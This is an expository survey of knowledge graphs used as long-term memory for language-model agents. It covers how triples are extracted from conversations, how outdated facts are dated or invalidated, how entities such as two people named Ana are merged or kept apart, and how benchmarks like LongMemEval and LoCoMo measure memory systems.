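# Knowledge graphs as memory for language-model agents: storing, forgetting and correcting entities and relations

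## What it means to store an agent's memory as a graph

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps or sessions through tools, an environment or a conversation. Its long-term memory is a store outside the model that keeps information between sessions. Many agents store passages of text. Some developers instead use a knowledge graph, a network in which each node represents an entity, such as a person, place or thing, and each connection is a labelled relation that records a fact about two entities. A language model builds the graph as the agent works, extracting entities and relations from conversations and action logs.

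### Why the store sits outside the model

A language model reads only what is in its context window, the limited text it can take in at once. Windows have grown a great deal, and *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) already described methods that handle millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It still considered a long window a poor form of memory, because the agent has to carry its whole history through every action, which takes a lot of computation and makes relevant details hard to find. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that models use long inputs unevenly and that the contents of a window vanish when the session ends. Training the information into the model's parameters would make it last, but then nobody could read it, cite it or easily correct it.

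Agent memory is closely related to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, point out that this technique has mostly been used on collections whose documents seldom change. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, draw a similar distinction, describing an agent's memory as something that persists and keeps changing as the agent acts.

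Suppose a user tells an assistant on 3 March 2026, "My sister Ana moved to Lyon last month and works at a hospital there." On 10 May the user writes, "Ana from accounting sent me the budget," and on 2 September, "Ana moved back to Porto last week." Some months later the user asks where Ana lives.

The simplest store for these messages is a flat memory, a set of text passages with no relations between them. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of a memory into three stages: indexing, retrieval and reading. Indexing cuts the history into passages, such as one per session or one per exchange, and usually computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the text. Retrieval computes an embedding for the question and picks the k passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings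 a and b, a·b / (|a||b|), which is near 1 for texts on similar subjects. In the reading stage, the model receives the retrieved passages and writes the answer.

This procedure doesn't establish which Ana each message refers to. All three messages probably rank high for the question because each mentions an Ana, so the model has to sort out two women and two cities when it answers. That is easy with three messages, but if the system retrieves only ten of several thousand passages, it may include the March message and miss the September one. The model then answers Lyon.

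### Triples, nodes and edges

A triple stores one fact as an entity, a relation and a second entity, as in (Ana, lives in, Lyon). Together, the triples form the memory graph, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. Each edge is labelled with its relation and has a direction, because swapping the two entities would change the fact. *Mem0* (2025), which describes a memory system for assistants, accordingly defines the memory as a directed labelled graph.

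Nodes and edges also carry attributes. A node may have a short summary of the entity and an embedding of its name. An edge may have dates and a provenance link, which points from the fact to the episodes it came from. An episode is a piece of raw experience, such as a message or a step in an action log. Gao and colleagues propose a fuller record for any unit of knowledge, κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ), where c is the content, f the form in which the store keeps it, C the conditions under which it holds, π its provenance and ρ its status. The status covers confidence and whether the fact is an observation, an inference or a hypothesis. They note that developers often leave out the conditions and the provenance.

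Some writers use "memory graph" much more broadly. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts a plain conversation log as a graph in the form of a chain, and a flat memory as a graph in which every passage is linked to every other, weighted by similarity. Under this definition, we can't test whether a graph works better than stored text, because stored text is also a graph. We can test this under the narrower definition, in which a graph consists of triples with labelled relations.

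Researchers have also borrowed psychology's distinction between episodic memory, which holds past events, and semantic memory, which holds general facts. Kim, Cochez and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with laptops in *A Machine With Human-Like Memory Systems*. A person says where Karen's laptop is by recalling seeing it, but can say where laptops usually are without recalling a particular occasion. The paper's program stores both kinds of memory as triples with a fourth element. The fourth element is a time in an episodic record, such as (James's laptop, at location, James's desk, 42), and a strength in a semantic record. For example, (laptop, at location, desk, 10) means the agent has seen laptops on desks ten times.

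AriGraph and Zep instead keep raw observations or messages in the episodic part and the triples that a model extracts from them in the semantic part. "Ana lives in Lyon", with a date attached, would therefore be episodic for Kim and colleagues but semantic in Zep. Papers that appear to disagree about which kind of memory matters may be using these terms differently.

### The graph a careful person would draw

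From the three messages, someone who read attentively and kept the two women apart might produce these edges.

| From | Relation | To | True from | True until | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | has sister | Ana (sister) | no date | – | 3 March |
| Ana (sister) | lives in | Lyon | February 2026 | late August 2026 | 3 March, 2 September |
| Ana (sister) | works at | a hospital | 3 March or earlier | unknown | 3 March |
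| The hospital | is in | Lyon | no date | – | 3 March |
| Ana (accounting) | works in | accounting | 10 May or earlier | – | 10 May |
| Ana (accounting) | sent | the budget | 10 May or earlier | single event | 10 May |
| The budget | went to | User | 10 May or earlier | single event | 10 May |
| Ana (sister) | lives in | Porto | late August 2026 | – | 2 September |
| Ana (sister) | lived in | Porto | unknown | before the move to Lyon | 2 September |

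Several of these rows took judgement. The September message includes neither a surname nor the words "my sister", but the reader assigns it to the sister because "moved back" fits someone who had recently moved away. The phrase also implies an earlier stay in Porto, which no message explicitly mentions. Nobody has said the hospital job ended, but someone who moves from Lyon to Porto has very likely left it, so a careful reader marks the end date as unknown and does not present the job as current. The budget needs two rows because the event has a sender, an object and a recipient, while a triple can link only two entities.

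The most serious mistake here would be a false merge, which treats two different entities as one. If the user's sister and a colleague in accounting, both named Ana, shared a single node, the graph would attribute the sister's hospital job and move to Porto to the colleague, and the budgets the colleague sends to the sister.

### Four operations and the case for a graph

Yang and colleagues define four basic operations on a memory M. Write adds a unit m and yields a new memory, Write(m, M) → M′. Read takes a query q and returns the relevant subset M_q of M, Read(q, M) → M_q. Update modifies existing units to reflect new information, and delete removes units that have become obsolete or irrelevant. On 2 September the assistant should write the Porto edge and update the Lyon edge by giving it an end date. That update invalidates the Lyon edge, which means it marks the fact as no longer true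 but keeps it in the store. Forgetting means removal, and if the assistant removed the Lyon edge, it could no longer look up where Ana lived in June.

Existing systems differ in whether they delete outdated relations. AriGraph removes them from its graph. According to *GASim* (2026), Mem0's text version has a model choose whether to add, update, delete or do nothing when new information arrives, while its graph version marks an outdated relation invalid but keeps it. Wu and colleagues warn that a memory without real deletion could harm users' trust.

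People expected a graph to help because everything about one person is attached to one node. A search that finds the sister's node also finds her city, her job and her tie to the user. In a flat memory, as Anokhin and colleagues complained, these facts may be scattered over months of conversation. Edges also form chains, so a program can find the city where the user's sister works by going from the user to Ana, from Ana to the hospital and from the hospital to Lyon, even if no single message contains the answer. Dates on the edges separate past facts from present ones. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a question, asked after a user has moved, about where the user lived in February. A person can also read and correct a triple, unlike an embedding, which is a row of numbers. They can check the triple by following its provenance link to the original message.

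All of this depends on the triples being correct. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* traces many of the errors in such systems to entity extraction, which happens before any search of the graph. Gao and colleagues rate plain text above knowledge graphs for tolerance of noise. They also rate graphs without a fixed vocabulary of relations as low as text for counting and comparing across many facts. These ratings are their own judgments, not measurements, but they come from people who favour explicit records.

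### A short history

Graph memories for agents slightly predate the popularity of language-model agents. The "Room" environment of Kim and colleagues, from April 2022, simulates a space where people put down objects and an agent answers questions about where the objects are. Kim and colleagues chose triples because both people and machines can read them and because they fit existing commonsense knowledge graphs. In *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems* (December 2022), Kim, Cochez and colleagues gave the agent a third, short-term store and trained it to decide where to put each new record or whether to drop it. *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment* (2024) also represented the room's hidden state as a graph, and *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* (2026) continues this work.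 Because observations arrive as triples, no language model has to extract them, so researchers can study what to keep separately from extraction.

Early language-model agents stored their memories as text. Generative Agents (Park and colleagues, 2023) kept its simulated characters' experiences as written observations. Anokhin and colleagues, who used it for comparison, say it scores memories by recency, importance and relevance, and has the model write reflections on what it retrieves. In 2024, GraphRAG used a model to turn a collection of documents into a graph and summarise its clusters. In AriGraph, from the same year, an agent built its graph while exploring text-based games, and each observation was linked to the triples extracted from it.

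Commercial systems followed in 2025. Zep, a memory service for assistants, appeared in January with dated facts and links back to the source messages, and Mem0 appeared in April in text and graph versions. By February 2026, Yang and colleagues had devoted a survey to graph memory alone, which they call the frontier of research for 2025 and 2026. But Gao and colleagues, also writing in 2026, say that most external stores still belong to one system, which adds and retrieves information but does little to repair it or reason over it.

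### The two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on conversational memory comes from LongMemEval and LoCoMo. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. Human experts filtered and rewrote questions that a model had proposed, keeping about one in twenty. For each question, they then prepared sessions that mention the needed fact in passing. For example, a user might mention having bought a car while asking for help with insurance. A program inserts these sessions among unrelated ones. The standard histories are either about 115,000 or about 1.5 million tokens long.

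The questions fall into six types, and Wu and colleagues count a seventh for 30 questions they altered to rest on a false premise. The examples here are invented, except the one about the degree, which *SGMem* (2025) quotes from the benchmark.

| Type | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session, user | a detail the user mentioned | What degree did I graduate with? |
| Single-session, assistant | a detail the assistant supplied | Which hotel in Lyon did you suggest? |
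| Single-session, preference | fitting a reply to the user's tastes | Can you plan me a weekend away? |
| Multi-session | combining two or more sessions | How many of my relatives moved this year? |
| Knowledge update | the current value after a change | Where does my sister live now? |
| Temporal reasoning | dates and intervals | How long did my sister live in Lyon? |
| Abstention | admitting that the history has no answer | What is my brother's job? (no brother ever came up) |

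A language model, called an LLM judge, marks each answer right or wrong, and Wu and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. On knowledge-update questions, it accepts an answer that mentions the old value as long as it also gives the new one. Wu and colleagues chose filler sessions that don't contradict the evidence, so the benchmark probably contains few traps like the two Anas.

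LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) consists of long conversations between two named speakers, which models and people generated together from invented personas and timelines of events. The commonly used version has 10 conversations. *AMA* (2026) reports that they average 27.2 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each, far shorter than a LongMemEval history. This version has 1,986 questions, but many experiments, including those in *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), drop the adversarial ones and use the remaining 1,540. *AMA* counts 841 single-hop questions among these, which need one piece of the conversation; 282 multi-hop questions, which need several pieces combined; 321 questions about time; and 96 that require open-domain knowledge. *SGMem* instead uses a random sample of 500, so LoCoMo scores from different papers may not be based on the same questions.

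Penfield Labs' blog post *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports 99 errors in the benchmark's answer key for 1,540 questions, and a judge that accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. This is only one audit, but it is enough reason to put little weight on small gaps between systems' LoCoMo scores. The post also points out that the shorter LongMemEval histories fit whole into a modern context window. These histories can therefore show which memory design works better, but they can hardly show that an agent needs a memory system.

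### Three meanings of "bounded"

Writers also call agent memory "bounded", and they can mean different things by it. Let n be the number of episodes an agent has been through, S(n) the number of records in its store, and R(n) the amount of text the model reads to answer one question.

A memory can be bounded in what the model reads, meaning that R(n) stays below a fixed limit however large n becomes. Any store, even a flat memory that never drops a message, has this property if it retrieves only the best k items and the items are limited in length.

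A store may instead have a capacity C, a fixed maximum number of records, so that S(n) ≤ C for every n. Once the store is full, adding a record requires deleting another. Kim and colleagues use stores of this kind, and the difficulty is choosing which records to delete.

The store may instead grow more slowly than experience, so that S(n)/n falls towards zero as n increases. Merging duplicates could produce this, since a tenth remark that Ana lives in Lyon need not add another edge. Every store with a capacity meets this condition, but a store can meet it without having a capacity. For example, a store of √n records holds 1,000 after a million episodes and keeps growing without limit. Compression by a constant factor does not meet the condition, because a store that keeps one record for every ten episodes still doubles whenever the agent's experience doubles.

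Zep limits what the model reads but keeps every incoming message as a node, so its store grows at least as fast as the conversation. In AriGraph, the agent deletes outdated triples, so their number might level off in a house with a fixed number of rooms and objects, but the episodic part of the graph still gains a node at every step.

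## Turning experience into entities and relations

The language model extracts triples by following a prompt that specifies what to look for and how to write it down. Rasmussen and colleagues published prompts that Zep uses, so we can follow one message from beginning to end.

### From a message to dated facts

Zep processes one message at a time. The model receives the message, the time the user sent it, and the four messages before it, normally two exchanges between user and assistant. The model uses the earlier messages to interpret the current one, for example to resolve a pronoun such as "she", but extracts entities and facts only from the current message.

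The model first lists the entities. The speaker always comes first, even if the message is about someone else. The model then adds other significant people, things and concepts under their fullest names. It leaves out actions and relationships, which will become edges, and dates, which will become attributes of edges. For the message of 3 March, the list should contain the user, Ana, Lyon and the hospital.

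The model next reviews its list, removing entities it invented and adding any it missed. Zep then checks whether the graph already has nodes for these entities, as part of merging new records with old ones.

Once the list of entities is settled, the model extracts facts. Each fact must connect two different entities on the list, so an entity the model missed earlier can't appear in any fact. The model gives each fact a short label in capitals, such as WORKS_FOR, and a sentence with the details.

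In response to a separate prompt, the model then determines when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. It converts expressions such as "two weeks ago" into dates by counting from the time of the message. If a fact is in the present tense, the model uses the time of the message as its start. The model is not allowed to infer a date from a related event.

Applying these rules by hand to the March message gives roughly the following edges.

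| From | Label | To | Sentence | True from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | HAS_SISTER | Ana | Ana is the user's sister. | 3 March 2026 |
| Ana | LIVES_IN | Lyon | Ana moved to Lyon last month. | 1 February 2026 |
| Ana | WORKS_AT | Hospital in Lyon | Ana works at a hospital in Lyon. | 3 March 2026 |
| Hospital in Lyon | LOCATED_IN | Lyon | The hospital is in Lyon. | 3 March 2026 |

None of the facts has an end date yet. Zep also records when it creates an edge and when it invalidates one. An edge can therefore have four timestamps, two for when the fact held and two for when the system treated it as current.

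Two of these dates look odd. The present-tense rule gives 3 March as the date Ana became the user's sister, which is wrong. Another rule in the same prompt leaves the date blank if the text has no information about when the relationship began, so the model might leave it blank instead. "Last month" means some day in February, but the format requires an exact date and time. The published rules turn a bare year into 1 January but don't cover a bare month, so the model has to pick a day.

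The choice of label probably matters more. LIVES_IN describes a state that can end. The model could just as well have written MOVED_TO, which is closer to the user's words, but a move is a single event with no end date. The graph would then have no residence in Lyon to close when the user reports in September that Ana is back in Porto.

The four-message window also limits extraction. By September the March message is far outside it, so the model gets only the name Ana and can't determine which Ana the user means. A much longer window causes other errors. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) reports that, given more dialogue, the extracting model dropped minor facts or merged several into one bloated entry, although the prompt forbade merging.

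### Fixed lists and free labels

Zep lets its model create any label, while *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) limits nodes to nine types: person, organization, location, event, concept, artifact, preference, goal and skill. Its model must return JSON, and a program rejects the output if it can't parse it, if a node has a type outside the nine, or if an edge refers to a node that doesn't exist. These checks don't catch false records, such as a well-formed edge that wrongly places Ana in Lille.

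Rusu and colleagues fixed the types of nodes but let the model name the relations. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, instead constrained the model's output so that it could use only 28 relations, all from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge. This let them align the extracted triples with ConceptNet's own. Their model tended to encode the same fact differently in two sentences, so the two versions failed to match. To address this, they added rules to the prompt for how to write each kind of fact.

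A fixed list of relations can force a fact into relations that fit it poorly. Under the system's rules, "Ana moved to Lyon last month" becomes something like (ana, CapableOf, move), (move, MotivatedByGoal, lyon) and (move, HasContext, last month). This works for the system's task, which is comparing two sentences. But in a memory that lasted for months, everyone who moved would share the node "move", and the graph could no longer show who went where.

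Free labels avoid that problem but lead to near-duplicates. Anokhin and colleagues' AriGraph can have separate, unconnected nodes for "grill" and "grilling", and it relies on embeddings to find one from the other. For conversations, *MemORAI* (2026) takes a middle course, using a prompt with suggested relations by group, such as "lives in" for identity and "works at" for professional life, and an instruction to avoid inference.

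With free labels, models also produce very different graphs from the same text. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, gave seven models research articles on children's mental well-being without a schema. In the paper's 2026 revision, the graphs had between 6,890 and 10,307 nodes. In the graph by GPT-5.4, whose triples scored highest for accuracy, the largest connected piece contained only 0.4% of the nodes. Many nodes were long phrases, such as "infant television viewing at 12 months of age", which seldom recur word for word.

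This fragmentation weakens one of the main arguments for a graph, because a program can't follow a chain of edges between disconnected pieces. Chen and colleagues then had the models split compound phrases and add broader categories. The largest piece grew to 73% of the nodes for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only to 2% for GPT-5.4. Graphs built from personal conversation are probably less fragmented, since the same few names recur and many facts involve the user.

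### Facts that need more than two entities

The budget message of 10 May involves three entities. Zep can represent a hyperedge, an edge that joins more than two nodes, by storing the same fact on several edges, one for each pair of entities. A fact involving k entities needs up to k(k − 1)/2 edges, which is three for three entities and ten for five.

In the schema of Rusu and colleagues, the model can instead create an event node for the sending of the budget and connect it to Ana, the budget and the user. This keeps the parts of the event together but puts an extra step between Ana and the budget. Edges can also have attributes such as a duration or a quantity, so the model doesn't need a separate node for every detail.

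AriGraph links each observation to its triples through what Anokhin and colleagues call an episodic edge. This edge also shows which facts the agent learned at the same moment, but not what part each entity played. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026), a paper on question answering over knowledge graphs, instead attaches supporting triples to a main triple, on the grounds that an isolated triple may omit the evidence needed to interpret its relation.

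Sentences can hold all of this without any special structure. In Zep, the sentence on each edge can name the sender, the object and the recipient, even though the edge joins only two of them. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) describes a store that uses no triples. The model instead writes statements that can each be understood on their own, and marks each with the speakers it concerns and a type, such as plan or opinion. The drawback is that a program can't follow edges through such statements.

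### Action logs

An agent in a text-based game receives a description of its surroundings after every action. These descriptions are easier to turn into triples than conversation is. The game generates them, so they are true when they appear, use regular wording, mostly concern objects in one room, and contain no guesses, jokes or reported speech.

AriGraph's model extracts triples such as (hall, east of, kitchen) and (kitchen, has an unexplored exit, south). An ordinary program can then use the graph as a map to list exits the agent has seen but not taken, and to find a route when the agent chooses to go to a distant room. In principle the model can use any labels, but the program has to recognise which triples represent exits. Anokhin and colleagues coded those rules by hand, so AriGraph has a small fixed schema for movement within an otherwise free one.

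They tested the result in NetHack, a dungeon game, by showing their agent only its current room or corridor. It scored 593 on average over three runs, against 342 for another agent with the same restricted view and 675 for one that saw everything explored so far on the level. Scores varied widely between runs, but the memory seems to have made up for much of the missing view. In their simpler house games, the graph grew while the agent explored and then levelled off. They did not measure the graph's accuracy directly, because the model may use synonyms or arrange the same facts differently from a reference graph.

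The household-robot system in *L3M+P* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a much stricter graph. Its triples correspond to predicates in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A predicate is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this light is on". The developers define all the predicates in advance, and a planning program uses the triples as its description of the current situation.

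If E_t is the set of edges at time t, an update consists of a set to remove, E_t⁻, and a set to add, E_t⁺:

E_{t+1} = E_t − E_t⁻ + E_t⁺

Suppose someone tells the robot that Gary went to Alexander's bedroom and placed the red pen on the table. The model should remove the triples that put the pen in Gary's hand and Gary in Jessica's bedroom. It should then add two triples, one that puts Gary in Alexander's bedroom and one that puts the pen on the table there. The message mentions neither Jessica's room nor Gary's hand, so the model must read the existing graph to find what to remove.

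A program checks that each proposed triple has the right form and entity types. It returns any errors to the model, which tries again. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o updated the graph correctly in a simulated household.

| Part of the graph that the model saw | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 71.5% | 71% |
| Edges around entities the model selected | 77.5% | 92.5% |
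| The part that best matched the message | 96% | 98% |

Choosing the right part of the graph helped more than checking the output. In one failure, a resident had turned off the laundry-room light, and the model removed the triple recording that the light was in that room. The triple recording that the light was on stayed in the graph, and the robot later planned to switch off the light when it was already off. A check of form and type might well accept such a removal, since the removed triple is valid.

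L3M+P tracks only objects that the robot has seen, so it never adds a new entity because of something a person says. A conversational assistant can't work this way, because it learns about someone like the user's sister only from what the user says. It also can't have a complete list of relations in advance, because people talk about almost anything.

### How accurate extraction is

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging figure. It describes DualGraph, a research agent that builds a graph from web pages and uses the gaps in it to decide what to search for next. Shi, Ma and colleagues examined all 6,014 triples from the first round of 100 research tasks and classed 2.4% as anomalous. In 1.48% of all triples, the evidence was related to the stated relation but did not directly state it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted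 a relation's direction or meaning, for instance by reversing cause and effect. Only seven bad triples influenced a search before the system corrected them. The analysis doesn't explain who or what judged the triples, and it doesn't count facts that the model missed.

Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *GraphMERT*, report far worse results for medical text. They had Qwen3-32B, an open language model, build a graph from abstracts about diabetes. They compared this graph with graphs built by two other language models and by GraphMERT, a small model they trained for this task. LLM judges then used each triple's source text to decide whether to accept it.

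| Model that built the graph | Accepted by Qwen3-32B | Accepted by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.4% | 62.4% |
| GraphMERT | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.4% | 73.3% |

Some of the gap between 2.4% wrong and 60% rejected comes from the difference in tasks. The medical graph used relations with technical meanings, and Qwen3-32B often misused them. For example, it produced (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area), although a finding site is a part of the body. It also linked obesity and diabetes with seven different relations. Belova and colleagues accept none of these and consider only "associated with" valid. DualGraph's model had fewer ways to make an error because it extracted broad concepts and could describe relations in its own words.

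The studies also define error differently. Belova and colleagues told the judges to reject a triple if it added no new, medically meaningful information, so a true but trivial triple could fail. Shi and colleagues marked a triple as anomalous only if it departed from the evidence.

The choice of model also had a large effect. On the same medical task with the same judge, Grok 4 Fast scored nearly twice as high as Qwen3-32B. DualGraph ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which are also stronger than Qwen3-32B. Belova and colleagues advise against using graphs built by language models in medicine or law, but the 40.2% figure only weakly supports such a general warning.

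The ranking also depends on which model judges the triples. GraphMERT scores higher than Grok 4 Fast when Gemini is the judge, but lower when Qwen is. However, Gemini gave no clear verdict on 18.7% of Grok's triples, and the table counts these as not accepted. Of the triples it did decide on, Gemini accepted about 90% of Grok's and 81% of GraphMERT's.

Chen and colleagues later tested newer models, using GPT-4.1 to score the extracted triples from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for coverage of the text. GPT-4o scored 4.41 for accuracy and 4.62 for coverage, GPT-5.4 scored 4.83 and 4.95, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.59 and 4.83. Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 3.98 and 4.28, partly because it sometimes broke the output format. Five experts also scored 249 triples, and GPT-4.1's scores matched theirs exactly 81% of the time. These averages suggest that good current models extract most facts correctly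 from formal prose, but they can't be converted into error rates.

None of these tests used personal conversation, which has more pronouns, unfinished thoughts and ambiguous names. The HaluMem benchmark tests memory systems on conversation, so it is more directly relevant to how errors enter the graph.

### What a correct triple leaves out

An accurate triple can still contain less information than the sentence it came from. Boufouss and colleagues measured this loss by training the same small model in two ways. One version read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The other made the same decision without the sentences, using only triples and some background facts from ConceptNet.

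On simple image captions, the version with triples was right 89.7% of the time, 1.9 percentage points below the version with text. On longer passages with questions written to mislead a model, it was 9 to 14 points behind. These questions often depended on a date, a number, a comparison or a subordinate clause. About 600,000 additional training pairs raised the score on the harder passages by only 0.6 points, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gap must come from extraction errors, because another model produced the triples.

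Exact wording is the most obvious thing lost when text is turned into a graph. If the assistant recommends three hotels in Lyon and stresses one, the graph may link all three to the city in the same way. Rusu and colleagues suspect that this loss of emphasis hurts answers about what the assistant said earlier. In the cooking game used to test AriGraph, the agent needed the original observations to recall what the recipe said.

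Hedges are also easily lost in extraction. "Ana is thinking of moving to Lyon" should not become (Ana, lives in, Lyon). MemORAI provides relations such as "considering" and "is planning to" for statements like this. *NeuSymMS* (2026) has the model give each fact it extracts from conversation a confidence between 0 and 1. In its example output for "I just moved to Toronto", the user's residence gets 0.95. But one number can't show whether the speaker was unsure or the model was unsure what the speaker meant.

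Negation needs similar care, because dropping a "not" reverses a fact. NeuSymMS puts the negation into the relation, as in "no_longer_has" or "stopped", and Boufouss and colleagues use a separate set of negative relations. Some negative statements are still hard to store, such as "I don't have a brother", which mentions no actual person who could be the second node. Positive statements can also lack a second node. "Ana is exhausted" has only one entity, and Zep's rules require two for a fact, so the model must either treat exhaustion as an entity or leave the statement out of the edges.

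Separating an adjective from its noun can also make a stored fact false. Boufouss and colleagues normally separate them, so that "old man" becomes a man with the property of being old. They don't do this for phrases such as "former senator" and "fake gun", since a former senator is not a senator.

Conditional statements are harder to store as triples. If the user writes, "Ana will stay in Lyon if the hospital extends her contract," the triple (Ana, will stay in, Lyon) is false without the condition. A correct record must link one fact to another, which a plain triple can't do. Chen and colleagues warn that models may oversimplify conditional findings in scientific papers, and plans like Ana's have the same conditional structure.

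Finally, the triple (Ana, works at, hospital) doesn't show who said it, which matters because assistants make mistakes. Rusu and colleagues extract facts from the assistant's messages as well as the user's, so that the agent can recall its own recommendations. If the assistant wrongly guessed which hospital Ana works at, the guess could enter the graph beside what the user said. Their system labels each message with its speaker before extraction, but a later reader needs that label on the stored fact. MemORAI keeps the numbers of the source messages with each triple, and Zep links each fact to its source, so both can recover the speaker and the original wording if they keep the messages and look at them again when answering.

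### Model calls per message

The number of model calls varies widely between designs. Zep makes one call each to list the entities, review the list and extract the facts. It then makes a separate call to date each fact, so the March message, with its four facts, needs seven calls for extraction alone.

Merging adds to this. If E is the number of entities, Zep may need one call per entity to look for a match, one per fact to look for a duplicate, and one per fact to look for contradictions. The total is then at most

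3 + E + 3F

or 19 calls for the March message, not counting entity summaries. This estimate assumes that each call handles one item. A developer could combine several items in a call, and no matching is necessary when a search finds no similar records. The assistant also needs a call to write its reply, whatever kind of memory it has.

Rusu and colleagues use a single extraction call per message and match entities by name and embedding, without a language model. Even so, building graphs for all 500 LongMemEval questions was so expensive that they could afford only four full runs, including comparison runs. L3M+P needs two calls per update, one to find the relevant part of the graph and one to write the changes, plus any retries. Finding the relevant part first cut token use by about two-thirds compared with a version that read the whole graph every time.

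For an agent that already reads a lot, maintaining the graph can add relatively few tokens. It took 9% of DualGraph's tokens, while searching and reading web pages took 67%. A chat assistant has no comparably large use of tokens, so the graph's share is higher. The March message is only 14 words long, and each of those 7 to 19 calls has to include a prompt many times that length.

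## Merging new records with old ones: duplicates, contradictions and dates

On 10 May the model extracts an entity named Ana from a message about a budget, with only the last few messages as context. The graph already has an Ana, so the system must decide whether the two are the same person, a task called entity resolution. It has to do this before it can tell whether a new fact repeats, updates or contradicts an old one.

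### Finding candidates and choosing among them

Most systems search for a few likely matches for each entity and compare only those, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of entities. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of 21,131 entities from texts on agriculture, which gives about 223 million pairs.

Zep turns a new entity's name into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and looks for existing nodes whose names have similar embeddings. It also runs a word search over names and summaries, so a search for "Ana" can find a node named "my sister" if its summary mentions Ana. A language model then receives the candidates, the new entity, the current message and the four messages before it. The model determines whether the new entity duplicates an existing node and, if so, supplies the fullest name for it. Rasmussen and colleagues' published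 prompt instructs the model to use summaries as well as names, since one entity can appear under several names.

Calling a model for every entity was expensive, so Zep later put cheaper text rules in front of it. Zep's *Graphiti Hits 20K Stars! + MCP Server 1.0*, a post about the open-source library behind the service, explains that the program first estimates the Shannon entropy of a name's characters:

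H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the name that consists of character i. The program can compare long, varied names, which have high entropy, by their three-letter sequences. It sends short or repetitive names, which have low entropy, directly to the model. "Ana" has an entropy of about 0.9 bits and contains a single three-letter sequence, so comparing characters could show only that two names are both "Ana".

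Rusu and colleagues make this decision without a model. If an existing node has the same type and normalized title as the new one, their program treats the two as one entity. Otherwise, it computes an embedding from the new node's type, title and description, finds the nearest existing node, and merges the two if their cosine similarity is above 0.92. They chose this threshold by writing prompts that referred to the same entities in different words and checking which values merged them correctly. They set it high to avoid false merges, accepting that the program would miss more true ones.

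But the threshold never applies to two nodes with the same type and title, because the title rule comes first. If the extraction model titles two different people "Ana", their nodes merge automatically, regardless of their descriptions. The model can prevent this only by writing a more specific title, such as "Ana from accounting".

Other systems also use information beyond the name itself. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) combines spelling similarity, the other entities that appear alongside the name, and how close in time the mentions are. *H-Mem* (2026) accepts an exact match only if the types are compatible, then checks each node's known aliases for shared words and similar spelling. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, comparing only entities of the same type worked better than grouping candidates by meaning or by shared neighbours.

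Names alone don't reliably show whether two records describe the same entity. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a system that correctly merged "MBTA" with "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority" and correctly kept apart two entities named Brother Jack. But it wrongly merged two noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga, one of whom died in 1550 while the other married the emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. It also wrongly merged GSettings, an interface Linux programs use to handle their settings, with dconf, the software that usually stores them.

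*Entity resolution and deduplication*, a guide from the graph database company Neo4j, advises developers to rely more on context and authoritative identifiers than on similar wording. An employer's records might include a staff number for Ana from accounting, but a private chat has no such identifier, so only context can show whether two mentions of Ana refer to the same person.

### A false merge in May and a missed merge in September

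On 10 May the graph has one Ana, with a summary that probably covers her home in Lyon, her hospital job and her relationship to the user. Under Zep's method, the model compares that summary with "Ana from accounting", and the differences are a good reason to create a second node. Under the title rule, the program merges the two women into one node if the extraction model wrote only "Ana".

Suppose instead that the system handled the May message correctly and the graph has two Anas. The September message doesn't identify either, but a capable model could still pick the sister because her summary includes a recent move. A rule based on recency would favour the colleague, which is wrong, because the user mentioned her 115 days earlier and the sister 183 days earlier. If the two nodes are titled "Ana" and "Ana from accounting", the title rule picks the sister, but only because the user happened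 to mention her first.

If a model can't confidently match Ana to an existing node, it may create a third one, an error called a missed merge. The new node then lists her home as Porto, while the sister's node still lists it as Lyon.

### Why a false merge costs more

Rusu and colleagues say they set a high threshold because a false merge can't be reversed in their system and corrupts every edge attached to the two entities. A missed merge leaves redundant nodes, but a later check may combine them or a search may find them together.

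When Cognee, another memory system, merges a group of supposed duplicates, it keeps the most connected node and moves all the other nodes' edges onto it. It then combines the descriptions and deletes the other nodes along with the embeddings of their names. Cognee's *Entity Deduplication* guide warns that the operation is destructive.

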